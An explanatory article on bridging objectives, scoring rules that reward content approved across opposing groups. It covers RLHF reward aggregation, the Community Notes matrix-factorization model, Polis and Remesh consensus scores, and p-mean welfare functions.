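# Bridging Objectives: Rewarding AI Outputs That Opposing Groups Both Approve

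## What it means to reward approval across opposing groups

A bridging objective is a scoring rule that favors content endorsed by people on opposing sides. Social platforms and civic discussion software were the first to use such rules, to rank posts, comments and fact-checking notes. Researchers now also use them to evaluate language models' answers and to train the models to give better ones. The rule gives each item a bridging score, which is higher the more widely approval of the item spreads across the opposing groups.

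Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether their city should move money from the police to social services. A hundred residents, eighty of whom favor the move, will rate the reply. An answer that argues for the move would get approval from 90% of supporters and 10% of opponents. An answer that gives each side a paragraph and then acknowledges the tradeoffs would get approval from 70% of supporters and 65% of opponents. The developer has to decide which answer to reward.

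Counting individual approvals favors the one-sided answer, 74 to 69. Counting by group can reverse that result. A group's approval rate is the share of its members who approve an item, from 0 to 1. The one-sided answer has approval rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and the two-sided answer has 0.7 and 0.65. Three ways of combining such rates recur in the literature. The utilitarian score averages approval over people or over groups. The maximin score is the approval rate of the least satisfied group. The Nash score is the product of the groups' approval rates, or their geometric mean.

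| Score | One-sided answer | Two-sided answer |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, over persons | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Utilitarian, over groups | 0.50 | 0.675 |
| Maximin | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Nash (product) | 0.09 | 0.455 |

Real ratings are less stark. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate chatbot answers on 20 divisive issues, such as police funding. Answers that took a side scored about 0.75 with people on that side and just under 0.5 with their opponents. Answers that gave each side a paragraph scored 0.68 with conservatives and 0.69 with liberals. (These are average ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which are similar to approval rates but not identical.) With these scores, averaging over people would select the one-sided answer only if that side made up more than about 78% of the raters. In an evenly split country, plain averaging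 and bridging would usually select the same answer. They select different answers when one group is much larger, or when the method of collecting opinions hides how strongly the smaller group objects.

### How pooled ratings let the larger group win

Both conditions can arise in the usual way of training chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings, and then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out, the standard reward model gives each answer y a single number r(y) and chooses the numbers so that

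P(a random annotator prefers y to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′)))).

The formula treats annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around one right answer. In an example from *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), 60% of annotators like direct replies and 40% like careful caveats, so the trained model will be direct with everybody.

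Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, showed that this happens because a single reward model learns a weighted sum of each group's preferences, with weights equal to the groups' shares of the data. They then had GPT-4 play annotators from two groups with different tastes and varied the mix. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted one group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When that group was outnumbered two to one, accuracy fell to 49%, about chance, and at ten to one it was 42%. They proposed learning a separate reward model for each group and training the chatbot on whichever group it currently serves worst, which uses the maximin score as the training target.

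*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment that supports the same conclusion. Keeping groups of preferences apart while learning the reward raised overall accuracy from 46.9% to 67.9% and shrank the gap between the best-served and worst-served group from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Both experiments used controlled settings in which the groups' tastes were known in advance. They establish the mechanism, but it is harder to say how much it distorts a commercial chatbot, whose annotators disagree about some things and agree about most.

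Pooling annotators' preferences can produce some bridging by accident, which accounts of "majority rule" in training tend to skip. With unlimited data and a reward model free to give any answer any score, the method ranks answers by their Borda score, a term from voting theory for the chance that a random annotator prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues point out that this favors broad acceptability, so a broadly tolerable answer can beat one with fewer but keener supporters.

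Training on annotators' pooled preferences does not reliably reward answers that both sides approve. Suppose 60% of annotators belong to one camp and 40% to the other, and they compare an answer for each side and a compromise. If everyone ranks their own side's answer first and the compromise second, the majority's answer wins. The compromise overtakes it only when more than one in eight people in each camp prefer the compromise to their own side's answer. Many developers also reduce annotators' choices to a majority vote before fitting a model, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 95% one.

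### Ovadya's case against engagement ranking

The argument for rewarding bridging began with social media, before chatbots were a widespread concern. Most large platforms use engagement-based ranking. They predict which posts a user will click, comment on or linger over, and show those first. *Bridging-Based Ranking* (Ovadya, 2022), a paper for Harvard's Belfer Center, argued that this rewards people for being divisive.

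The argument concerns what people produce more than what they see. Threats draw people's attention, especially threats from a rival group, whether or not the threats are real. A ranking system that promotes whatever gets attention therefore directs more of it to whoever supplies them. Attention brings money, status and votes, so politicians and journalists learn to supply more, and careful reporting loses its audience. Ovadya would keep the ranking system but change what it rewards. Given two articles on immigration, one likely to leave readers ranting and one likely to help opposing sides understand each other, the platform would promote the second. In his simplest illustration, with a green party and a blue party, the top post in a green user's feed is by a blue author, because it is the only post that members of both parties liked.

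This focus on incentives gives the proposal its advantage over rival reforms. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and Ovadya notes that messaging services such as WhatsApp have had many of the same troubles in Kenya, India and Brazil without any engagement ranking. Letting users choose their own ranking system might improve what each of them reads, but it would do little to change which behavior benefits politicians and newspapers. Every ordering of posts rewards somebody, so a platform can't avoid choosing whom to reward.

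Later evidence supports part of the diagnosis. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's engagement ranking selected angrier and more hostile political posts than a chronological feed did, and that users were less likely to prefer the political posts it picked. When they instead ranked posts by what each user said they wanted, the feed had fewer partisan posts, but mainly because it dropped posts from the other side, so giving individuals what they ask for is evidently different from bridging.

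Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram that brought back chronological feeds found no effect on political attitudes, including polarization. Ovadya would expect chronological feeds to fail as a cure, but the result also suggests that ranking may matter less to polarization than he feared. He conceded at the outset that scholars disagreed about how far recommendation systems cause division and that platforms had released too little data to settle the question. He also conceded that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism and that frivolous content could crowd out information the public needs. He proposed leaving such decisions to a citizens' assembly, a representative sample of the affected public that would hear from experts and could reject bridging.

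### From news feeds to mediators

Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, went on to describe a wider family of "bridging systems". On their account, recommender systems, civic discussion software and human mediators all decide which of many possible messages will get a group's limited attention. A feed fills a slot on a screen, discussion software picks the comments that everyone will see at the end of a consultation, and a mediator gives one person the floor while another waits. Each also needs some picture of how the people involved relate to one another, which the mediator gets by observing them and the software gets from votes.

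Any of these systems bridges to the extent that its choices increase mutual understanding and trust. Ovadya and Thorburn's aim, which they borrow from conflict mediation, is to make conflict better, so that opponents can argue, bargain or cooperate without contempt. They say explicitly that they do not want to move everyone toward the middle.

The practice predates its name. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) traces the first implementation to YourView, a 2012 Australian policy forum. The discussion tools Polis and Remesh followed, as did Community Notes, X's fact-checking feature. Its developers linked their algorithm to Ovadya's term in *Birdwatch* (2022).

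This wider account is useful because it gives designers a goal against which to check their formulas. Its proponents acknowledge that a formula can miss that goal. Puppy videos may win approval from every camp and do nothing for political debate. People on the left and the right may share a prejudice against a minority, and a post that voices it would bridge them. Many would also say that some divides should not be bridged, and destructive conflict has at times driven social change. Changing how attention is allocated also cannot undo violence or poverty where those divide people.

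### Approval, understanding and hostility

"Bridging" can mean that an item wins approval from both sides, helps each side understand the other, or makes the two sides dislike each other less. Ovadya and Thorburn's goal is mostly about understanding and trust, but understanding is harder to measure than votes. Konya and colleagues observe that designers most often turn the goal into "diverse approval," ranking items by how well they do among people who would normally disagree.

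Rewarding approval across opposing groups assumes that the answers both sides approve of will also inform readers and help them understand the other side. But opponents may both approve of an answer because it tells neither of them anything, and a reader may learn a lot about the other side from an essay he hates.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) provides the best field evidence. The study used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings against a control group in the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. Across all five rankings, hostility toward the other party fell slightly, and the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Empathy with the other party did not change significantly.

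One of the five rankings, which the team called Diverse Approval, replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to value. It appeared to reduce hostility, but the effect was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against using approval to lower hostility, because only 1,433 people saw the feed and the approval was predicted rather than measured. Two other rankings did reduce hostility significantly, without scoring approval. One promoted compassionate and curious posts and demoted insults and outrage, and the other added news from reliable outlets. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) had also found an effect without scoring approval, as moving hostile posts up or down the feed changed users' feelings toward the other party.

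Utilitarian, maximin and Nash scores use only approvals as input. Community Notes and Polis likewise rely on people's helpfulness ratings and votes. All of these methods measure bridging as approval by both sides. Researchers have to test separately whether a high score also brings understanding or goodwill.

### What divides the field

Even for people content to measure approval, choosing how to score it is a moral choice. If two groups approve of one answer at rates of 1.0 and 0.4, a second at 0.8 and 0.55, and a third at 0.62 and 0.6, the first has the highest average, the second the highest product, and the third the highest minimum. Each score strikes a different balance between total satisfaction and the satisfaction of the least satisfied group. Economists call such a rule a welfare function. Designers do not always say which one they use, and for Community Notes it takes some work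 to find out.

A second dispute concerns blandness, which means winning approval by saying little that anyone could object to. Critics of the Borda rule have long complained that it rewards blandness, and a score that penalizes strong objections from any group seems to encourage it too. A chatbot trained on such a score could learn to give vague answers.

Rewarding approval across opposing groups requires someone to define those groups. A score that compares Democrats with Republicans will detect disagreements between the parties but may miss one that divides the members of both. Stray and colleagues found that Americans' positions on labor unions and the death penalty are only loosely related to the liberal-conservative divide.

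Finally, a claim that opposing groups both accept may not be more likely to be true. In an experiment by Jason Burton and colleagues, described in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*, a thousand Americans stated their beliefs on six topics before and after reading short feeds. Posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved brought the two groups closer together in some cases, but the improvement in factual judgments came from a different feed, whose posts the researchers had selected for accuracy.

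## How Community Notes scores agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes lets users of X (formerly Twitter) write short explanations to go under posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it to everyone if a formula based on those ratings gives it a high enough score. The score reflects approval that the raters' viewpoints don't explain. Conservatives are expected to like a note that leans conservative, so their approval adds little to its score. A note gains more when people who usually rate notes in opposite ways both like it, because their viewpoints can't explain the agreement.

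### Why the designers stopped counting votes

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch, with 500 participants on its first day. At that stage a note qualified if 84% of its ratings were "helpful". In *The Making of Community Notes*, a 2024 interview with the team that built the feature, Baxter, Coleman and colleagues explain why they dropped the 84% rule. X publishes the ratings and the scoring code, which makes a simple vote count easy to manipulate. The team also wanted notes that people across the political spectrum would find helpful, and if most raters were on one side, a note could reach 84% with that side's support alone. They tried several kinds of algorithm, including variants of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, before settling on bridging.

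The Community Notes team's main argument for requiring agreement across viewpoints is that notes are meant to inform people. Keith Coleman, who runs the product, questions the point of showing a correct note that will not inform anyone. If readers think the note is biased, showing it may also reduce the trust that other notes depend on. So when people who usually disagree can't agree on a note, X doesn't show it. Jay Baxter, the engineer who led work on the algorithm, adds that such people can often agree even on the most divisive subjects when a note is specific, for instance when it points out that a video shows a bombing from two years ago. The team was less sure in 2022, when *Birdwatch*, its paper from that year, conceded that a system that needs agreement across parties could end up working well only on trivial topics.

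### The model

Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". Together the ratings form an enormous table with a row for each rater and a column for each note. Almost all of it is empty, because most people rate only a few notes. Community Notes analyzes the table with matrix factorization, a technique that film and shopping sites use to predict what a customer will like. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

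predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

The global intercept μ represents how readily people in general rate notes as helpful, and the rater intercept i_u represents how lenient the rater is. The viewpoint factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single scale. Their product is positive when the two fall on the same side of zero and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The note intercept i_n is the part of the note's ratings that viewpoint and leniency don't explain, and X uses it as the note's helpfulness score.

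Suppose μ is 0.2 and two raters each have an intercept of 0.1, but their factors are 0.8 and −0.8. For a partisan note with a factor of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.1, the model predicts a rating of 0.88 from the first rater and −0.08 from the second. For a note with a factor of 0.1 and an intercept of 0.45, it predicts 0.83 and 0.67. The first rater's predicted ratings are about equal, so only the second rater's show that the second note bridges and the first doesn't.

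The model learns every factor from the ratings alone, so people who rate notes alike end up with similar factors. Its input doesn't include who is on the left or the right, or even that there are two sides. Polis, the civic discussion software, sorts participants into groups before it scores anything, while Community Notes places raters along a line. In *Gaming Consensus*, a joint paper by Stanford researchers and X's team, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) say that this line typically corresponds to political orientation.

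The model could give each person several factors. In 2022, adding a second factor only reduced the error on ratings held back for testing from 0.076 to 0.073, and the team stayed with one. X still uses a single factor, which limits the disagreements the model can detect.

To find all these numbers, the system minimizes

Σ [(actual rating − predicted rating)²] + λ_i (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + λ_f (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²).

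The first term is the prediction error. The other two are penalties that pull every intercept and factor toward zero, which keeps the model from overfitting to a handful of ratings. *Birdwatch* gives λ_i as 0.15 and λ_f as 0.03, so the penalty weight on intercepts is five times the weight on factors. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), X has kept those values and now refits the model every hour for about 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters.

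When a note's intercept reaches 0.40, the note earns the status "Currently Rated Helpful" and X displays it. In the 2022 version, an intercept of −0.08 or lower made a note "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Notes in between have the status "Needs More Ratings".

Selvam and colleagues explain that, with each rater's leniency and factor held fixed, scoring a note amounts to fitting a straight line. Each point is one rating of the note, with the rater's factor on the horizontal axis and the rating, minus μ and the rater's leniency, on the vertical axis. The slope of the line is the note's factor. The line's height at a rater factor of zero is the note's intercept, which is its score, so the score estimates how much a rater with no lean would like the note.

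### Why one-sided support earns so little

This estimate is easy when raters come from both ends of the scale. When they all come from one end, the points sit in a single cluster and lines with very different slopes fit them equally well, so the same approval could mean that the note is good or that it suits its audience. The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, which makes it attribute as much of the approval as it can to viewpoint first. The designers chose this weighting because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one.

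Suppose every rater of a note has the same factor f and approves of it. Call the support that the model explains, after subtracting μ and the raters' leniency, S. The note's intercept i and factor g must then satisfy i + f × g = S. Many pairs do, and the model picks the one with the smallest penalty, 5i² + g². The minimum falls at g = 5 × f × i, which gives

i = S / (1 + 5f²).

The intercept gets 1/(1 + 5 × 0.25), or 44%, of the explained support at a factor of 0.5, and 17% at a factor of 1.

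| Factor shared by all raters | Share going to the intercept | Share if the penalties were equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 80% |
| 1 | 17% | 50% |

The difference in penalties can decide whether a note appears. If μ and the rater's leniency add up to 0.3, a "helpful" rating leaves 0.7 to explain. If every rater has a viewpoint factor of 0.5, the note's intercept can't exceed 0.31, no matter how many raters approve. With equal penalties, it could reach 0.56 and pass the threshold.

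If an equal number of raters at −0.5 also approve the note, the line is flat and the intercept approaches 0.7. If they all reject it, the line slopes steeply and the intercept is about 0.2, so the note fails. That 0.2 is the midpoint between the two sides' average ratings, which is relevant to what welfare function the score represents.

The example holds the raters' factors fixed, while the real system refits them along with the other parameters. The example also suggests that an approving rating from someone who shares a note's lean can lower the note's intercept. This violates monotonicity, the requirement that extra approval never lowers a note's score.

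On a plot of intercepts against factors, the notes form a diamond. The highest and lowest scores go to notes near the political center, and the most partisan notes score in the middle of the range. Baxter says that the algorithm imposes this shape, so the diamond is not evidence of which notes are good. He adds that different penalties might have produced a star, though under any similar method most notes would still lack agreement across viewpoints.

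Because of the penalty on intercepts, a note also needs enough ratings to reach the threshold. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty has the same effect as adding about nine ratings with no leftover support to every note. A note with ten real ratings needs average leftover support of about 0.76 to reach an intercept of 0.40, while a note with a hundred needs about 0.44. This makes it harder for a few early enthusiasts to push a note over the threshold, but it also holds back well-liked notes that few people see.

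### The rules around the model

X has surrounded the model with other checks. Selvam and colleagues, Laprevotte and documentation from X (2025) describe the main ones:

- A note's own factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a note that splits raters sharply stays hidden even if its intercept is high.
- The note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from raters with positive factors and four from raters with negative factors. X sometimes requires more.
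- Raters can tag a note as incorrect. If raters whom the model does not expect to use that tag do so surprisingly often, the note has to reach a higher intercept, or X blocks it altogether.
- X marks a note "Not Helpful" if at least three raters on each side have rated it, its helpfulness ratio is 0.4 or less on each side, and the average of the two ratios is 0.3 or less.
- X looks for accounts whose ratings are suspiciously alike and can drop their ratings. It also recalculates the intercept without the most active 0.1% of raters, and again from only the ratings that it asked contributors for. A poor result can delay or block the note.
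- A note that qualifies waits at least 30 minutes before it appears. The wait can last up to 180 minutes if a second model predicts that the note will soon lose its status, according to X.
- The note's status can change until two weeks after someone wrote it, and then it locks.

X also runs separate versions of the model for regions where the feature is newer and for particular topics. Since late 2025, another scorer, which X calls Gaussian, has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings after the main model has evaluated them.

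The rule requiring four ratings from each side sorts raters into two groups, which the model itself does not do. The rule splits raters at zero, so someone with a factor of 0.02 counts as much toward the positive side's minimum as someone with a factor of 0.8. A note can therefore meet this requirement with ratings from moderates alone, though the model still takes into account how far apart raters are.

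The system also filters out some raters, which affects whose agreement counts. In the 2022 version, it fitted the model once, gave notes provisional labels, and then dropped raters whose early ratings had matched those labels less than 66% of the time. It also dropped people who had written too many poor notes. Together these filters removed about half of the raters and ratings before the final fit. X's *Contributor helpfulness scores* defends filtering as a way to reduce misuse and give more influence to people with a good record. Filtering surely keeps out some vandals, but it also removes people who persistently disagree with the system's labels, so the remaining agreement is partly among people who tend to accept them.

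### The 2022 survey experiment

Before the national launch, the team tested whether the chosen notes helped ordinary Twitter users. The main surveys included 7,387 people in December 2021 and 15,935 in April 2022, none of whom had taken part in the pilot. Everyone saw posts that volunteers had annotated. One random group saw a post without a note, another saw it with a note, and both said whether they agreed with the post's main claim. A third group saw the post with its note and said whether the note was helpful.

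The December survey compared ways of choosing notes. People who saw notes chosen by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading post than people who saw no note. For notes that passed the old 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. Democrats rated the matrix-factorization notes about 3 percentage points more helpful than notes from the simpler methods, and Republicans about 10 points.

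In April the team tested its chosen algorithm on new notes. The notes reduced agreement with the post's claim by about 26%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. The share of people who strongly disagreed with the claim rose from 29% without a note to 44% with one. Overall, 64% of users found the notes helpful. Although the notes had passed a bridging test, nearly 80% of Democrats found them helpful, compared with only about half of Republicans.

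The experiment gives good evidence that these notes inform readers. It gives weaker evidence that bridging works better than a supermajority vote, because that comparison comes from the December survey alone. The survey used only 38 notes, and the team used its results to choose the algorithm, so the chosen algorithm may have scored well partly by luck. That would explain the smaller effect in April, although the April notes also had to meet a lower threshold than the one for publication, which could have made them less effective.

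Notes made people less likely to agree with a post's claim but had no significant effect on whether people called the post accurate. The researchers suspected that some readers accept that a specific claim is wrong but still feel that the post reflects a larger truth.

### Most notes never appear

By January 2025 volunteers had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9% were rated Helpful and therefore displayed, 4.0% were rated Not Helpful, and 88.1% had no verdict. Yet 59.7% of the 126.9 million individual ratings were "helpful". Laprevotte reports that in 2026 X publishes 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post.

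Some notes get no verdict because raters on opposing sides don't agree, and others because too few people rate them. Critics tend to focus on the first cause, and Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes notes held up by a lack of consensus between opposing sides. Laprevotte found evidence of the second cause in 529,847 notes without a verdict that had passed every check in the main model except the intercept threshold. About a third of them had enough average support to pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. Among the older notes in that third, 44% received no further ratings after their first day from raters whose votes counted.

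The designers defend publishing only a small share of proposed notes. Baxter says that many proposed notes are inaccurate or badly written, and that people value the feature because its standard is high. This is reasonable, but it doesn't justify leaving a well-liked note unpublished because nobody else rated it.

Agreement can also break down once a note is public. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) studied 437,396 notes from the period up to July 2024. X displayed 10.0% of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their Helpful status and disappeared. Ratings surged after a note was published. People whose rating history resembled the note writer's became more favorable to the note, while people with opposing histories turned against it. Notes on political and health posts were especially likely to disappear.

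The authors see this as a vulnerability to polarized rating. It may also be a correction, since a note's first raters are a small sample and publication attracts a larger one. Both probably happen. The waiting period X now imposes should prevent some of the quickest reversals, but it also delays notes, which makes them much less effective.

### What notes do to the spread of posts

The first evidence on how notes affect sharing came from Twitter. The company randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others, and those who saw a note were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet the post. This kind of test measures individual choices, but not how many other people never receive a post because someone decided not to share it.

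Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online*, measured the effect of notes on whole posts. They tracked 40,074 posts from March to June 2023 for which someone had proposed a note, and 6,753 of these received one. They compared each post that received a note with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts that never got a note but had spread in the same way before the note appeared. The estimated effect of the note is the gap between the two over the next 48 hours.

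| Measure | Reduction after the note appeared | Reduction over the post's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 45.7% | 11.4% |
| Likes | 43.5% | 13.0% |
| Replies | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Views | 14.0% | 5.7% |

The two figures for reposts differ so much because notes arrive late. They imply that about three quarters of the reposts these posts would have had without a note came before the note appeared. A note roughly halves the reposts that remain. Notes also shortened the chains in which one person reposts from another, by more than the overall fall in reposts would predict.

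Matching posts on past engagement cannot fully remove one weakness of the method. Raters could agree on the posts that received notes, while on the comparison posts they disagreed or too few people voted, so interest in the two kinds of post might have faded differently anyway. The researchers ran a check in which they pretended that each note had arrived an hour earlier, and they found no effect in that hour, which is reassuring. Laprevotte also cites other studies that found reductions of 45% to 62% in reshares, so the effect on posts that receive notes seems well supported. The effect on misinformation across the platform is much smaller, because most misleading posts receive a note too late or never receive one.

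### Adoption by Meta, TikTok and YouTube

Meta announced in January 2025 that it would adopt the approach on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and it has since ended its third-party fact-checking program in the United States. Meta started with X's open-source algorithm. Its guide *Community Notes*, updated in September 2026, describes the same principle, that a note appears only when people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Contributors choose between "helpful" and "not helpful", with no middle option, and their ratings count once they have submitted ten. A note does not limit how widely Meta distributes the post.

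By that date Meta had fully launched the feature only in the United States. It was beginning tests in 16 Latin American countries, where it would keep its fact-checkers until it was confident that notes worked well. According to Laprevotte, Meta published only 6% of the notes proposed early on in the United States, and concluded that the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate to expand to more countries.

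TikTok and YouTube have piloted similar features, but it is less clear whether they use the same mathematics. Selvam and colleagues know of no publicly disclosed bridging algorithm for fact-checking other than the matrix factorization used by X and Meta. Only X publishes its ratings and code, so nearly everything outside researchers have established about how the score behaves comes from X.

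## Scores built from group approval rates: product, minimum and average

Unlike Community Notes, many bridging scores start with groups and combine their approval rates into one number. Ovadya and Thorburn call the underlying idea "diverse approval" in *Bridging Systems* (2023), but that idea doesn't specify how to combine the rates. Polis multiplies them, while Remesh, another platform for large group discussions, takes the lowest.

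Both rules resemble economists' welfare functions, which combine measures of each person's well-being into one rating for the whole society. A bridging score uses groups in place of persons and approval rates in place of well-being. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) likens Remesh's score to the egalitarian welfare function associated with the philosopher John Rawls, which rates a society by its worst-off member. Remesh's score applies this rule to groups instead of individuals.

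### Polis finds the groups and multiplies their rates

Polis is open-source software for online consultations. Taiwan used it when deciding how to regulate Uber. Participants see one short comment at a time and agree, disagree or pass, and they can add comments of their own. Polis works out the opinion groups from the votes alone, in steps that Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, set out:

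1. Polis puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each comment. Agreement counts as 1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. It fills each empty cell with the average vote on that comment and drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven comments.
2. It reduces the table to two dimensions with principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which people's votes differ most. On the resulting map, people who vote alike sit close together.
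3. It sorts the people on the map into clusters, trying every number of groups from two to five, and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best-separated groups. A new number has to come out best four times in a row before Polis adopts it.

Polis then estimates the approval rate of comment c in group g as

P(g, c) = (1 + agreements in g) / (2 + votes in g),

and multiplies these rates across the groups. The product is the comment's group-aware consensus. If 40 of 50 voters in one group agree with a comment and 12 of 20 in the other do, the rates are 41/52 and 13/22, or 0.79 and 0.59, and the score is 0.47.

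The extra 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from producing extreme rates. They also set the rate to one half when a group hasn't voted. If 50 people in one group have approved a comment and nobody in the other has seen it, the comment therefore scores 0.49, slightly more than the comment in the example. Passes count as votes, so a pass lowers a comment's rate as much as a disagreement does.

Polis's makers chose the product to prevent a "tyranny of the majority". The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, explains that one small group united against a comment can keep its score low even if every other group supports it unanimously. If all 20 voters in the smaller group above had disagreed, the group's approval rate would have been 1/22 and the comment could not have scored above 0.05. The product is more likely to pick a comment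 with 70–80% support in every group than one that only a couple of large groups support.

The score also depends on how many groups Polis finds. Support of 75% in every group gives 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five, so scores aren't comparable between consultations with different numbers of groups. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analyzed 119 Polis conversations, and 85 of the 114 with a recorded number of groups had two. But the number isn't very stable. Polis starts each update from its previous grouping, so the result depends partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes from scratch in 112 conversations, the number of groups changed in 42 of them, usually upward.

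Anthropic has used group-aware consensus to help train a language model. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), its researchers used Polis to ask about a thousand Americans how an AI system should behave. They wanted a public version of the company's "constitution", the list of written principles it trains its models to follow. They took the comments with the highest group-aware consensus until they had 95 distinct ideas, rather than setting a required level of agreement. The company's own list had 95 ideas, and they expected training to go more smoothly if the two lists were alike.

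### Remesh takes the lowest rate among groups named in advance

On Remesh, the organizers choose the groups before the discussion begins, for instance by age, religion, party or nationality. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, the statement's score is

a_min(s) = the smallest a(s, G) among the chosen groups.

Nobody can vote on thousands of statements, so Remesh predicts most of the votes from the ones people do cast.

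In 2023 Konya and colleagues used this score to write guidelines for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. Each of the three projects involved more than 1,500 Americans, took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The team selected the responses with the highest minimum approval, had GPT-4 turn them into draft rules, and revised the drafts with experts and then with the public. Between 75% and 81% of Americans surveyed supported the final guidelines, as did 70% to 75% of the least supportive demographic group. These are good results for the process as a whole, but they don't show how much using the minimum contributed, since the team didn't run a version that selected responses by their average approval.

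A score based on group approval rates is useful when one side turns up in greater numbers. Konya and colleagues expected this in their 2024 project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, and they didn't want to turn people away to balance the groups. When the score is the minimum of the two sides' approval rates, a side with 20 participants can hold a statement back as effectively as a side with 60. The project ended with joint statements that at least 84% of participants on each side supported.

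When there are many groups, the minimum can be low by chance alone. If 12 separate groups of 25 people come from populations that each approve a statement at a rate of 70%, the lowest observed rate will average about 55%. Predicted votes add further error. The peacebuilding team worried that a statement that bridged the main divide could fail because the software had wrongly predicted low approval in, say, one age group. They therefore used the Community Notes model to make a second list of statements with a high intercept and little lean, and kept every statement on either list.

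### The family that joins average, product and minimum

The average, the geometric mean and the minimum are all members of one family, the p-means. For two groups that make up shares w and 1 − w of the population, with approval rates a₁ and a₂, the p-mean is

M_p = (w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p).

At p = 1 the formula gives the ordinary average, which here equals the share of all people who approve. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, a₁^w × a₂^(1−w). As p falls toward minus infinity it becomes the minimum, and group sizes stop mattering. Lowering p gives more weight to the less satisfied group. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough mathematical treatment of these scores, treats the formula as a welfare function in which a group's utility is its approval rate. It leaves out values of p above 1 because those would reward uneven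 approval.

Suppose two groups of equal size rate three answers to a political question. The partisan answer argues for one side, the bland answer says little that anyone could object to, and the substantive answer makes definite claims, some of which the second group dislikes.

| | Partisan | Bland | Substantive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | 0.95 and 0.15 | 0.55 and 0.55 | 0.85 and 0.50 |
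| Average (p = 1) | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.675 |
| Product | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| p = −10 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The average gives the partisan and bland answers the same score, so it doesn't distinguish broad lukewarm approval from one-sided enthusiasm. Every other score in the table ranks the partisan answer last. The substantive answer ranks first unless p is below about −7, so only scores close to the minimum rank the bland answer first.

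The substantive answer's approval is 30 percentage points higher than the bland answer's in the first group and 5 points lower in the second. The bland answer would have the higher average only if the second group's approval of the substantive answer fell below 0.25. That threshold is 0.36 for the product and 0.41 for the harmonic mean. Under the minimum, the bland answer scores higher after any loss in the second group, however much the first group gains.

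On real comments, the product and the minimum often give similar results. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) used the minimum to score comments from four Polis conversations, one about ride-hailing in Taiwan and three about climate policy in Austria. Each conversation had two main groups, and the minimum closely tracked the product. This is expected for a long list in which both groups like some comments and dislike others. The choice could matter more when a developer trains a language model on the score, because training pushes the model toward whatever scores highest.

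### How closely the product matches Nash welfare

Nash welfare is the product of everyone's utilities, where a utility is a number for how well off someone is. Apart from a small adjustment for low vote counts, Polis's product is the Nash welfare you get by treating each group as one person whose utility is the group's approval rate. With the groups fixed, the product ranks comments in the same order as the equally weighted geometric mean, which is the p = 0 case with equal weights. The geometric mean in Blair and colleagues' family weights groups by size, so it can rank comments differently when group sizes differ.

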